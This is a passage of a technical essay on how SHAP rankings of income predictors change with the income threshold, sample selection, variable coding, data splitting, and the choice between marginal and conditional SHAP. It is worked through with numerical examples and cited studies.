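When the outcome is whether income exceeds a threshold, a predictor counts only if it helps to separate people above the threshold from people below it. Suppose half of all workers have a degree and, independently, a fifth work part-time. Part-timers earn $15,000 without a degree and $20,000 with one, while full-timers earn $40,000 without a degree and $70,000 with one. If the threshold is $25,000, all full-timers and no part-timers are above it, so in a model that predicts perfectly, hours score 32 percentage points and the degree scores zero. If the threshold is $50,000, only full-time graduates are above it, and the degree scores 40 points and hours 16.

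The best-known income dataset in machine learning, UCI Adult, records whether a person's income is above $50,000. It contains 48,842 people from a 1994 US survey, and SHAP's own census example uses it. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) counted more than 300 papers on algorithmic fairness that used the dataset. They traced the data to the Current Population Survey and rebuilt a close match that includes actual dollar incomes. They found that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of income overall in 1994, but the 88th among Black people and the 89th among women. A model can therefore be accurate for these groups by nearly always predicting an income below $50,000. A simple logistic regression was right for 85 percent of people overall, 91.4 percent of Black people and 92.7 percent of women.

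Ding and colleagues then varied the income threshold from $6,000 to $70,000 and retrained the model each time. Its accuracy and measured unfairness changed substantially. They were studying fairness, not rankings, but a ranking from UCI Adult also depends on the threshold, since it lists what separated roughly the top quarter of earners in 1994 from everyone else.

The replacement dataset, ACSIncome, has ten predictors for 1,664,500 people from the 2018 American Community Survey. The software that supplies it, folktables, lets the analyst change the income threshold, but the default is still $50,000. About 37 percent of people in the 2018 data were above that threshold, compared with 24 percent in 1994. ACSIncome measures total personal income, which includes pensions and investment income as well as pay, so age may rank higher than it would in a model of wages. *Data Representativity for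 Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) starts from the same records but predicts log income without a threshold, which keeps the differences among people who would otherwise be grouped together.

### Who is in the data

Analysts who predict log income usually have to leave out people with no income, because zero has no logarithm. The ACSIncome dataset also excludes them, keeping only people over 16 who usually worked at least one hour a week and had an income of at least $100. A ranking from such data describes differences among people with jobs, and a variable that mainly affects whether people have a job can disappear from it.

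Suppose 10 percent of adults have a health condition that keeps many of them out of work. Thirty percent of people with the condition have jobs, compared with 80 percent of other adults, and everyone with a job earns $50,000. If the data include all adults and count the earnings of those without jobs as zero, people with the condition average $15,000 and the others $40,000. In a model that uses only the condition, its mean absolute SHAP value is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 × $25,000 = $4,500. If the data include only workers, the value is zero, and an employment ministry would not learn from that ranking that the condition matters.

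Leaving out people without jobs can also distort the effects the model fits for the remaining variables. If childcare costs more than a low-paid job pays, mothers who could get only such jobs may stay at home. The mothers left in the data are then the better-paid ones, so the model fits a smaller pay gap between mothers and other women than it would if everyone worked.

Many studies keep only full-time workers, which removes much of the variation in hours. Suppose a model adds $800 a year for each weekly hour, and people's hours are on average 10 hours away from the mean. The mean absolute SHAP value for hours is then $8,000. Among full-time workers the average distance might be only 4 hours, which would lower the value to $3,200 even though the model still adds $800 an hour. If the value for education is $5,000 in both samples, education moves from second place to first.

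The LSE exercise covers 113,654 people aged 18 to 64 who work at least 35 hours a week. Men in this group average $29.63 an hour and women $26.66, a gap of 10 percent, while the headline figure from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics is about 18 percent. LSE attributes its smaller gap to leaving out part-time workers. That can't be the main reason, because the Bureau's headline figure also covers only full-time workers. But the Bureau compares median weekly pay, and men in full-time jobs tend to work longer weeks, so at least some of the difference probably comes from LSE's use of hourly pay. Unless analysts report which workers they include and how they measure pay, readers can't tell why sex ranks lower in one study than in another.

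When Ding and colleagues trained a model in one US state and tested it in another, accuracy could rise or fall unpredictably, so a national ranking may not describe a particular region.

### Which variables go in

When an analyst leaves out a predictor, the model gives some of its credit to the variables correlated with it. In the running example, people one standard deviation higher in education average 0.6 higher on the occupation score. If the survey has no occupation data, the model of log income becomes

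$$f = (0.1 + 0.3 \times 0.6)E = 0.28E$$

and education's score rises from 0.08 to 0.22. If living in the capital region scores 0.15 in both models, education is below it in the first and above it in the second. Nothing about the value of education has changed, and a reader comparing the two studies would need to see both lists of variables to understand why they disagree.

Analysts also construct variables from others. The LSE exercise includes potential experience, which labour economists calculate as age minus years of schooling minus six, assuming that people start school at six and work from the day they leave. The data don't directly record how long people have worked. The exercise's model of whether a worker is in the bottom, middle or top third of wages uses age, schooling and potential experience together. In this model, one more year of schooling at the same age raises the score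 for the top third by 0.21. The schooling coefficient for the top third is −0.07, but the extra year of schooling also reduces potential experience by one year, and potential experience has a coefficient of −0.28. Read alone, the schooling coefficient would wrongly suggest that education lowers people's chances of high pay.

Marginal SHAP values for this model would rank potential experience well above schooling, because its coefficient is four times as large and it varies much more between workers. But potential experience adds no information beyond age and schooling, so the analyst could drop it and get essentially the same predictions with a different ranking.

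A constructed variable ranked first in a recent study of internet access. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities*, Han (2026) predicted how far each of 83,359 US census tracts (small areas, typically with a few thousand residents) falls short of the national median rate of broadband subscription. The model, a gradient-boosted tree ensemble, had 65 predictors, including 14 that Han had built in advance by combining variables. One was the logarithm of median income multiplied by the share of adults with a bachelor's degree.

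| Version of the model | First | Second | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the 14 combinations | Income times education, 0.0230 | Log median income, 0.0182 | 53.3% |
| Without them | Log median income, 0.030 | Share without a high-school diploma, 0.010 | 53.4% |

Removing the combined variables did not reduce accuracy, because trees can combine two variables by splitting on one and then the other. In the second model, pairs of income and education variables still had the strongest joint effects. Han concludes that the product ranked first because the trees concentrated the joint effect in a single variable, and doesn't treat it as uniquely informative. Any analyst who builds combined variables can easily run this check. The resulting list is also easier to use, since agencies run programmes to raise income or education, not the product of the two.

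Han also excluded 23 variables about internet use, such as whether households had an internet subscription, because they nearly duplicated the outcome. Income surveys contain similar variables, such as how much tax people pay or whether they receive a benefit that depends on low income. Either would probably rank near the top because it is so closely tied to income, so its rank would not help explain why incomes differ. Cerqua, Letta and Pinto (2024), in *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data*, advise against using any predictor that the analyst could calculate directly from the outcome.

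### How the variables are coded

Most models need numerical inputs, so analysts often turn occupation into a set of yes-or-no columns, one for each job type except a baseline. Suppose manual, clerical and professional jobs are equally common, and a model of log income adds 0.3 for clerical work and 0.6 for professional work, with manual work as the baseline. Suppose also that education has a score of 0.25. The analyst can report occupation's score in several ways.

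| Method | Occupation's score | Education's place |
|---|---|---|
| List each column separately | 0.27 (professional) and 0.13 (clerical) | Second |
| Add the two columns' scores | 0.40 | Second |
| Add each person's two SHAP values, then average the sizes | 0.20 | First |

The second method overstates the importance of occupation because it adds up amounts that partly cancel. A professional gets +0.4 for being professional and −0.1 for not being clerical, a total of 0.3, but adding the absolute values gives 0.5. The scores of separate columns also depend on the baseline. If the analyst makes clerical work the baseline, the two remaining columns score 0.13 each, although every prediction stays the same.

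In a model that just adds its terms, the third method gives the marginal SHAP value of occupation as a whole, but for other models it can be wrong too. Splitting occupation into columns turns one player into several, so the calculation includes coalitions that specify that someone isn't a manager but not what job they do. When marginal SHAP fills in the unknown columns with other people's values, it also creates composite people who have two occupations, or apparently none.

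Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2021), in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, prove that treating all the columns that encode a variable as one player gives the same conditional SHAP value as the original variable, while adding up the columns' values generally doesn't. They tested this on the UCI Adult data, using a random forest with four predictors: marital status, type of employer, race and education. Across 5,000 people, education looked important when they added up its columns' values and unimportant when they treated the columns as one player. The order of the variables differed between the two methods in 10 percent of cases.

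For marginal SHAP, *On marginal feature attributions of tree-based models* (2023) calls adding up the columns "a common misconception". It recommends the Owen value, a version of the Shapley value for grouped players that counts only orders in which members of the same group arrive one after another. Analysts can avoid the problem by using software that accepts occupation as one variable, such as the boosting package CatBoost.

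Sorting a numerical variable into bins can also change its rank. Suppose workers are spread evenly between the ages of 20 and 60, and predicted pay rises by $1,000 with each year of age. Age scores $10,000. If the analyst replaces age with two groups divided at 40, each group's average is $10,000 from the overall average, so the score is still $10,000. If the division is at 28, the score is $6,400, because 80% of workers are in a group whose average is only $4,000 from the overall average. A predictor scoring $8,000 would rank below age with the first division and above it with the second.

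In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) trained gradient-boosted trees on ACSIncome data for 46,144 people in Virginia to predict who earned over $50,000. They sorted age into different numbers of bins, covering either equal ranges of years or equal numbers of people, and retrained the model each time. As the number of bins grew, age became more important and its average place in people's individual rankings rose. For some people, age moved by up to 20 places. A shift that large is possible with only eight predictors because occupation and other categorical predictors are split into yes-or-no columns, which makes the ranked list much longer. For people whose most important predictor had been age, it often dropped by three to five places.

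In another test, Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only the ages they gave it when calculating SHAP values. For one person, replacing exact age with the median age of one of 12 bins cut the size of age's SHAP value from 0.99 to 0.37 and moved age from first place to fifth. The retraining tests are more relevant to income rankings, because analysts who bin age usually do so before fitting the model.

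They also merged the four categories of race, which were White, Black, Asian and other. When they kept one group separate, combined the rest and retrained the model, the average SHAP value of race fell whichever group they kept. An analyst who merges small groups to simplify a survey may therefore make race look less important without intending to. Most of the reported shifts concern individual explanations, where ranks vary more than in an average over thousands of people. But the average importance of age rose steadily with finer bins, so the overall ranking can change too.

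### Keeping each person on one side of the split

Some surveys interview the same people every year, and each interview becomes a separate row in the data. If the analyst randomly assigns 80 percent of the rows to training and 20 percent to testing, almost everyone in the test set who was interviewed ten times will also have rows in the training set. The model can then score well on the test by matching people to their incomes from other years in the training data.

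Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017), in *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, illustrate this with four people who each walk at a constant speed. Two healthy people walk at 1 and 0.4 metres per second, and two people with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. If the analyst splits ten recordings of each person at random, a model can diagnose all four correctly by matching each test recording to a training recording at the same speed, even though speed doesn't separate the healthy from the sick. If the analyst instead keeps all of a person's recordings in either the training set or the test set, accuracy falls to about 50 percent, no better than guessing. Saeb and colleagues found the same pattern in smartphone data from 30 volunteers, where a model had to recognise activities such as walking and sitting. When rows were split at random, the error rate was about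 2 percent even with data from only two people. When whole people were held out, it started at 27 percent and fell to about 7 percent as the number of people in training grew.

In an income survey, a detailed background variable can identify individuals, as walking speed can. Suppose the survey recorded a childhood test score to one decimal place, and only one person scored 71.3. A tree can isolate that person with splits at 71.25 and 71.35 and predict their average income in the training years. This would work equally well if the score were a random number. Family wealth in dollars or an exact date of birth could identify people in the same way, and so could a combination of less detailed variables, such as birthplace, parents' schooling and number of siblings.

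Cerqua and colleagues tested different ways of splitting income data for 3,058 US counties from 2000 to 2019 into training and test sets. They recommend splitting by county, so that no county is in both sets, when the goal is to predict income in counties without income data. The tree ensembles and the linear regression looked more accurate when random rows were held out than when whole counties were. The ensembles did worst when whole states were held out, probably because neighbouring counties resemble one another. They say that most of their conclusions also apply to repeated data on individuals, where siblings in the same survey could cause the same problem as neighbouring counties.

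The right way to split the data into training and test sets depends on the purpose. If an agency wants to forecast next year's income for people it already has on file, the same people can be in both sets, but the test years must come after the training years and the predictors must date from before the income they predict. Breaking those rules inflated accuracy most in the 2009 recession. A random forest predicting which counties' incomes would fall scored 0.692 with information from 2009 or later and 0.442 without it, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing.

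Identifying people also distorts the ranking. Each split that isolates a person moves the prediction towards that person's income, and SHAP credits the variable used for the split. Variables with many distinct values benefit most because they give trees more places to split. In data on passengers of the *Titanic*, *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) found that SHAP gave credit to the passenger's ID number. This spurious credit disappeared when the calculation used, for each tree, only passengers it hadn't trained on and multiplied each SHAP value by the actual outcome before averaging. The multiplication lets contributions that are as likely to be wrong as right cancel out, whereas the mean absolute value counts them all as importance. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) reports that a deliberately pessimistic version of SHAP also gives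 less credit to uninformative variables with many values, but doesn't claim to remove the bias completely.

Testing a model on people whose records were all left out of training shows when it has memorised individuals, but doesn't stop it from doing so. The analyst should also split the data by person when choosing settings such as tree depth, so that memorising people no longer improves the validation score. Rounding test scores and grouping dates of birth by year also help, though the choice of bins can change where those variables rank.

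## Predictors that move together, such as education and occupation

People with more schooling tend to have better-paid occupations, and people who have spent longer with one employer tend to be older. When predictors overlap like this, marginal and conditional SHAP divide the credit for what they share differently, sometimes by enough to change the ranking.

### Two ways to fill in an unknown predictor

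Marginal SHAP can combine values that no real person has. Suppose only a 25-year-old shop worker's age is known. If marginal SHAP fills in the education and tenure of a 50-year-old with a doctorate and 15 years at the same employer, the model predicts the income of a 25-year-old with a doctorate who started the job at age ten. Conditional SHAP takes the missing values only from other 25-year-olds, so it never creates this combination.

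In notation, let $x_S$ be the person's known values and $X_{\bar S}$ the unknown ones. The two value functions are

$$v_{\text{marginal}}(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big] \qquad v_{\text{conditional}}(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

In the running example, the model is $f = 0.1E + 0.3O$, the correlation between education ($E$) and occupation ($O$) is 0.6, and the person has $E = O = 1$. If the relationship is linear, people with $E = 1$ average 0.6 on occupation, and people with $O = 1$ average 0.6 on education.

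| What is known | Marginal prediction | Conditional prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Education | 0.1 | 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.28 |
| Occupation | 0.3 | 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.36 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The SHAP values are again averages over the two orders in which the predictors can arrive. These are the steps for conditional SHAP:

| Order of adding | Education adds | Occupation adds |
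|---|---|---|
| Education first | 0.28 − 0 = 0.28 | 0.40 − 0.28 = 0.12 |
| Occupation first | 0.40 − 0.36 = 0.04 | 0.36 − 0 = 0.36 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 0.16 | 0.24 |

Marginal SHAP gave education 0.10 and occupation 0.30. Conditional SHAP gives them 0.16 and 0.24, which also adds up to 0.40. Education gets more of the total because knowing that someone is well educated already suggests that they have a well-paid job. If the correlation between the two predictors were zero, the two versions would agree, and as it approached one, conditional SHAP would give each predictor close to half of the total.

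The ranking scores change too. If both predictors follow a normal distribution, education's mean absolute SHAP value rises from 0.08 in the marginal version to 0.14 in the conditional one, while occupation's falls slightly, from 0.24 to 0.23. Occupation still comes first, but an unrelated predictor with a score of 0.10 would rank above education in the first version and below it in the second.

Conditional SHAP can also credit a predictor that the model ignores, like body mass index in the model of mortality. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) derives this credit for a linear model that uses only one of two correlated predictors. The unused predictor gets half of the used predictor's coefficient, times the slope that links the two, times the person's value for the unused predictor. If the income model were just $0.3O$, education would get 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.09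 of this person's 0.30, although changing the education entry would never change a prediction.

### The dispute over which version is right

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that Lundberg and Lee's shortcut, the marginal version, was right and their conditional definition was wrong. They treat a model as a device whose inputs cause its output. Changing the value in the education field does not change the value in the occupation field, so the other inputs should keep their ordinary distribution, as they do in marginal SHAP. This reasoning concerns only the model, so it needs no assumption about how education affects occupation in the world.

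The main example in Janzing and colleagues' paper has two yes-or-no predictors that always agree, each "yes" for half the people, and a model that outputs the first. For someone with "yes" on both, the prediction is 0.5 above average. Marginal SHAP assigns all of that 0.5 to the first predictor, while conditional SHAP assigns 0.25 to each. Janzing and colleagues wrote the paper partly to discourage other researchers from "improving" SHAP with better estimates of the conditional version.

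Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, found the same effect in real data. They fitted a regression to predict diabetes progression in 442 patients from ten measurements. The fitted model used only three of the ten, but conditional SHAP also gave credit to the other seven. They are particularly concerned about discrimination audits, where conditional SHAP may suggest that a model uses a prohibited characteristic when it does not.

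Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to compare each person with a single reference person, chosen to suit the purpose. In a loan decision, for example, the reference could share the applicant's age, so that the explanation leaves out age, which the applicant can't change. They object that averaging over a population can give different credit to two predictors that the model treats identically. Suppose two qualifications each add the same amount to predicted pay, but 10 percent of people have one and 50 percent have the other. Someone with both is credited with 0.9 of that amount for the rarer qualification and 0.5 for the more common one. Janzing and colleagues reply that this makes sense, since the rarer one does more to set the person apart from the average.

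The argument for conditional SHAP is that marginal SHAP relies on predicted incomes for people who can't exist, and those predictions may be arbitrary. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tested how much this matters in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, using simulated data with 20 predictors. In 99 percent of rows, all 20 values agreed, apart from some noise. In the rest, the first five values disagreed with the other fifteen, and a tree-based model learned to identify these odd rows without error. A correct explanation of an odd row should give the five largest SHAP values to those five predictors. Marginal SHAP failed to do so for a quarter of the odd rows when there was little noise and for two-thirds when there was more, while conditional SHAP failed far less often. Marginal SHAP mixes values from different rows, which created new odd rows, and the model's predictions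 for them distorted the averages.

Frye and colleagues also question whether it means much to say that a model "uses" a predictor. When predictors are closely related, an analyst can change a model so that it no longer depends on one of them but still makes almost the same predictions. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on the UCI Adult data, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same prediction as the original for 98.5 percent of people. Marginal SHAP gave sex a value of zero in the new model, while conditional SHAP gave similar values for both models.

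Sundararajan and Najmi worry that an audit will wrongly flag a model that ignores sex, while Frye and colleagues worry that it will miss a model that uses stand-ins for sex. Both errors are possible because a model's predictions can be related to sex even if the model doesn't use sex as an input. A marginal SHAP value near zero for sex in an income model therefore indicates only that the model makes little direct use of sex, not that its predictions are unrelated to it.

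Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP values depends on the purpose, and they tested one case of each kind. In the first, they trained a model to predict default on loans from the lending site LendingClub. They ranked each applicant's predictors by SHAP value and set up to ten of the top predictors to their averages. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the marginal ranking than when they followed the conditional one. But the model was linear on the log-odds scale, where a marginal SHAP value equals the drop in log-odds from setting the predictor to its average. The marginal ranking was therefore certain to lower the predicted risk at least as much as any other.

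Chen and colleagues' second test measured how well SHAP rankings identify the predictors that drive an outcome. They took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended only on those 40. They then fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to keep a few predictors from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditional SHAP placed more of the 40 genes near the top than marginal SHAP did, because it gave some credit to genes that the Lasso had dropped in favour of correlated ones. When they instead fitted an Elastic Net, which spreads weight over correlated predictors, marginal SHAP placed about as many of the 40 near the top. Fitting the Elastic Net took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

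Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, reject both versions and call the choice between them a "catch-22". Conditional SHAP requires a second model of how the predictors are related, and its results depend on which variables the analyst includes in the calculation. Marginal SHAP depends on how the model behaves for people who could not exist, which it was not trained to handle. They cite an earlier demonstration in which researchers built models that discriminated against real people but behaved fairly on the artificial ones that Kernel SHAP creates, so the explanations did not show the discrimination.

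Kumar and colleagues give the example of a model with two predictors and a third that is their product, like Han's "income times education" in the broadband study. When marginal SHAP replaces the product with another person's value, it no longer equals the two predictors multiplied together. Chen and colleagues reply that having two versions of SHAP is not a fatal flaw, since each is meaningful in its proper context.

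Heskes and colleagues criticise both versions on causal grounds. In their example, a model predicts bike rentals from temperature alone, although season affects temperature. Marginal SHAP gives the same explanation for a 13-degree day in autumn as for one in winter, even though 13 degrees is cold for autumn and warm for winter. Conditional SHAP takes the season into account, but its values would be the same if temperature caused the season. Heskes and colleagues propose a causal version, which requires a diagram like the one for education and occupation. In the running example, its values depend on the arrows in that diagram.

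Researchers still disagree about whether to use marginal or conditional SHAP values. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional SHAP, warns that marginal values mislead when predictors depend strongly on one another. *InstaSHAP* (2025) also favours conditional values, arguing that marginal ones overemphasise a model's algebra, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) calls conditional values the standard. But *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes marginal values as the natural choice for finding faults in a model. It also says the choice of value function is often the most consequential decision in the calculation.

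For income rankings, Chen and colleagues' answer seems the most useful, with two qualifications. An auditor who wants to know what a lender's model responds to should use marginal SHAP, but also needs to check that impossible combinations of predictor values aren't driving the results. An agency that wants to know which predictors are informative about income would do better with conditional SHAP. In a further test, Frye and colleagues showed that conditional values reflect how informative each predictor is when a model predicts about as well as the data allow. They trained 1,024 random forests, one for each subset of ten yes-or-no questions about drug use, to predict whether someone had taken LSD. The average gain in accuracy from adding each question closely matched the conditional values from a single forest.

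A predictor can be informative and still add nothing to what the other predictors provide. If each respondent's answers to two survey questions match, conditional SHAP credits both questions, although the agency could drop either one without making the predictions less accurate.

### How near-duplicates divide the credit

Suppose education ranks first with a score of 0.30, ahead of hours of work at 0.20, and is measured by a single variable, highest degree. Another analyst uses the same survey but includes both highest degree and years of schooling, which are almost interchangeable. The model splits its weight evenly between the two.

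| Rank | One education variable | Two education variables |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Highest degree, 0.30 | Hours, 0.20 |
| 2 | Hours, 0.20 | Highest degree, 0.15 |
| 3 | – | Years of schooling, 0.15 |

Hours worked now ranks first, although education matters exactly as much to the predictions as before. A survey with five questions about education and one about hours would bias the ranking further, which is a reason to be wary of any ranking in which one topic has many more variables than another.

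With marginal SHAP, the split of credit between the degree and schooling depends on how the model distributes its weight. It could be 0.15 each, or 0.30 for the degree and zero for schooling, with little difference in the model's accuracy. Retraining can also change the split. With conditional SHAP, exact duplicates always get equal values, however the model weights them, because they carry the same information.

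Adding an exact duplicate of one predictor can also reduce the credit that conditional SHAP gives to other predictors. Kumar and colleagues derive the formulas for a model with two predictors, $A$ and $B$, and a copy of $B$. The credit for $A$ is normally half of what it adds when it comes first plus half of what it adds after $B$. When the copy is counted as a separate predictor, those weights become one third and two thirds, because $A$ comes after $B$ or its copy in four of the six possible orders.

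In the running example, suppose the survey records occupation twice, once from the worker and once from the employer, and the two records are identical. Education adds 0.28 when it comes first and 0.04 when it comes after either record of occupation, so its credit is now 0.28/3 + 2 × 0.04/3 = 0.12.

| Conditional SHAP | Education | Occupation (worker) | Occupation (employer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation recorded once | 0.16 | 0.24 | – |
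| Occupation recorded twice | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

Each occupation variable has lost credit, but their combined credit has risen from 0.24 to 0.28, at the expense of education. This can happen even if the copy is not in the model, as long as the analyst includes it among the players. Kumar and colleagues therefore warn that two audits of the same model can disagree if only one of them counts a stand-in for a sensitive characteristic as a separate player. Marginal SHAP avoids this problem, since education keeps its 0.10 and the two occupation variables share 0.30.

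Nearly identical predictors also cause trouble for methods other than SHAP. In *Pitfalls to Avoid when Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) trained a random forest to predict bike rentals from humidity, temperature and apparent temperature (how warm the day feels), where the two temperatures had a correlation of 0.992. They used permutation importance, which shuffles one predictor's values and records how much the model's average error grows.

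| Shuffling method | Temperature | Apparent temperature | Humidity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Among all days | 729 | 689 | 578 |
| Only in ways that fit the other predictors | 285 | 266 | 597 |

Humidity moves from last place to first under the second method, which measures how much a predictor adds when the others are already known. The measured temperature adds little once we know how warm the day feels. Neither ranking is wrong, but a reader who sees only the second might conclude that temperature hardly matters for cycling.

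### Age, schooling and experience

In earnings data, arithmetic ties age and schooling to potential experience, which is age minus schooling minus six, so any two of the three determine the third. The LSE wage exercise showed how this identity can give schooling a misleading negative coefficient. It also means that very different formulas can make identical predictions. Here are three formulas for log income, leaving out the constants:

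- Formula A: 0.10 × schooling + 0.015 × experience
- Formula B: 0.085 × schooling + 0.015 × age
- Formula C: 0.10 × age − 0.085 × experience

Formula B replaces experience in formula A with age minus schooling minus six, and formula C replaces schooling in formula A with age minus experience minus six. If everyone's experience equals their age minus schooling minus six, data on real people cannot show which formula is right. The ranking scores below assume that age and schooling are unrelated and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 12.5 and 2.5 years.

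| Method | Schooling | Experience | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP, formula A | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Marginal SHAP, formula B | 0.17 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Marginal SHAP, formula C | 0 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Conditional SHAP, any of the three | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Schooling ranks first under two of the formulas and last under the third. The scores for formula C are so large because they depend on impossible combinations of values. Suppose the average person is 40, with 12 years of schooling and 22 of experience. If marginal SHAP keeps someone's age at 60 but sets their experience to the average of 22 years, the formula predicts an income more than seven times the average person's. Someone with those values would have left school at 38. Among real people, the large positive term for age and the large negative term for experience almost cancel.

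Conditional SHAP gives the same scores for all three formulas because it uses only combinations of values that occur in the data. This is the strongest practical argument for using it on earnings data. However, the scores don't show which variables the fitted model uses, since age gets credit even in formula A, which leaves it out.

Some surveys record how long people have actually worked, and then the identity holds only approximately, because people spend time unemployed, ill or looking after children. With age and schooling already in the model, the only new information in experience is the length of people's career breaks. A model can therefore tell the three apart only by comparing people who took breaks with people who didn't, and those groups differ in other ways too, so small changes in the data can shift a lot of weight between the three variables. Trees have the same problem, since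 they can split on any of the three to separate younger workers from older ones.

### Removing one of a pair

The simplest remedy is to drop one of two overlapping predictors before fitting the model. Without years of schooling, highest degree returns to 0.30 and ranks first again. Molnar and colleagues call removing dependent predictors the safest option, but say it is usually infeasible because in most datasets nearly every predictor is related to another.

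Removing one of two near-duplicate predictors works well because the other stands for both and the model loses almost no accuracy. But the ranking still doesn't show which of the two mattered. A reader who sees "highest degree" at the top may infer that employers pay for the certificate, when they might pay for the years of learning. The analyst can prevent this misreading with a label such as "education (measured by highest degree)".

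Removing one of two related predictors hides more when they are less closely related. In the running example, removing occupation more than doubled education's score, and readers of that ranking could not tell that most of the score was credit transferred from occupation.

The analyst has to drop one of age, schooling and experience, and the choice changes what the schooling figure means. Formula B drops experience and gives 0.085 for each year of schooling among people of the same age. Formula A drops age and gives 0.10 among people with the same experience. The figures differ because, among people of the same age, those with an extra year of schooling have had a year less at work. Either comparison is reasonable as long as the analyst says which one was used.

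Analysts sometimes use SHAP to choose which predictors to keep. In *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring*, Schwartz, Wang and Fang (2025) trained a large model on the LendingClub loans, ranked its predictors by SHAP and kept the top ten, reducing the number of predictors by 88.5 percent. Simpler models fitted to those ten were about as accurate as the original. Schwartz and colleagues recommend checking correlations after this selection, but for an income ranking it is safer to check them first. In the example with two education variables, an analyst who kept only the top-ranked predictor would keep hours and drop education, the stronger predictor.

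Analysts usually check for related predictors with a table of correlation coefficients, but Molnar and colleagues point out that these can miss strong relationships that aren't linear. Hours of work, for example, might rise with age until the forties and then fall, which could give a correlation near zero even though age strongly predicts hours. They recommend adding at least one measure that detects such curves.

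### Treating a group as one player

The analyst can give related predictors a joint score instead of dropping some of them. In the running example, education and occupation together get 0.40 in both versions of SHAP, because no correlated predictor is left outside the group. More generally, the two versions agree on the scores of groups that are unrelated to one another, so good grouping can remove much of the disagreement between them.

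As with occupation's yes-or-no columns, adding up the conditional SHAP values of a group's variables can give a different score from treating the group as one player. When the survey recorded occupation twice, the two variables' values added up to 0.28, but occupation got 0.24 as a single player. Treating the group as one player is better for a ranking because the group's score then doesn't depend on how many variables the survey used for it.

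Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, group predictors by how closely they move together in the data. They measure this for each pair with Kendall's tau, which compares the order of people on one predictor with their order on the other, and an algorithm then merges the most similar predictors step by step. They add up the SHAP values within each group. Several related predictors might each miss the top ten but reach it as a group, so grouping can bring up a topic that no single variable represents well.

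One study applied SHAP to groups of related predictors in a model that predicts mortgage default. The model used 28 summaries of customers' bank accounts, which formed twelve groups. Conditional and marginal SHAP still disagreed after grouping, because the groups were related to one another. For one customer, the same group raised the predicted risk more than any other according to conditional SHAP, and lowered it more than any other according to marginal SHAP.

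A group score doesn't show how much each member contributes, and members with opposite effects can cancel out. The analyst's choice of groups can influence the ranking, deliberately or not. A group called "job characteristics" that combines occupation, industry, tenure and firm size will probably rank above education because it contains more variables. A group can also be too broad for policymakers to act on, since a ministry can fund schooling but not "socioeconomic position". Analysts can limit these problems by choosing the groups before seeing any SHAP values and by listing each member's score under the group's.

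Grouping also doesn't fully solve the experience problem. If the analyst combines age and experience into "career stage", those two variables still determine schooling, so marginal SHAP would still give schooling 0.20, 0.17 or zero, depending on the formula.

### Estimating the conditional values

To compute conditional SHAP, analysts have to estimate, for every coalition, how the unknown predictors are distributed among people who share the known ones. They can look for those people in the data, but few remain once several predictors are known. In a survey of 10,000 people, with unrelated predictors that each have five equally common categories, about 16 people match a given person on four predictors, about three match on five, and usually nobody matches on six.

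Exact matching fails when every value is unique, as dates of birth or incomes in dollars nearly are. Sundararajan and Najmi show that each predictor then gets the same credit, whatever the model does, because the first predictor added already identifies the person. They tried matching people with similar values instead, but the results changed with the definition of "similar", and they found no clear way to choose a definition.

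Aas and colleagues propose four methods. The first assumes that the predictors follow a joint normal distribution, so a formula gives the averages, as in the running example. The second keeps each predictor's actual distribution and assumes normality only for the links between them. The third uses real people and gives more weight to those who resemble the person being explained. The fourth uses this weighting when few predictors are known and one of the two normal methods when many are, because few people closely match the person on many predictors at once.

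They compared these methods with existing ones on simulated data for which they could calculate the true conditional values. The average errors in the hardest test, which had ten related predictors and skewed distributions, were as follows.

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP (marginal) | 1.182 |
| Tree SHAP | 1.181 |
| Joint normal distribution | 0.377 |
| Similar people | 0.307 |
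| Similar people, then normal distribution | 0.199 |

In a simpler test with three predictors, Kernel SHAP did worse than all the new methods once the correlation exceeded 0.05. These errors measure the distance from conditional SHAP, so they can't establish that conditional SHAP is the right target, but they do show that Tree SHAP doesn't produce conditional values. Frye and colleagues reached the same conclusion about Tree SHAP in their drug-use test, where it roughly followed the marginal values.

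Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*, compared a wider range of methods, including some that train another model to predict the income model's output from only the known predictors. They recommend assuming a distribution for the predictors when the analyst knows its shape almost exactly. Otherwise, they suggest either a model that generates realistic values for the unknown predictors or a regression similar in type to the income model. The regressions take longer to train than the methods that generate values but then compute each person's SHAP values faster, so they suit a ranking that averages over thousands of people.

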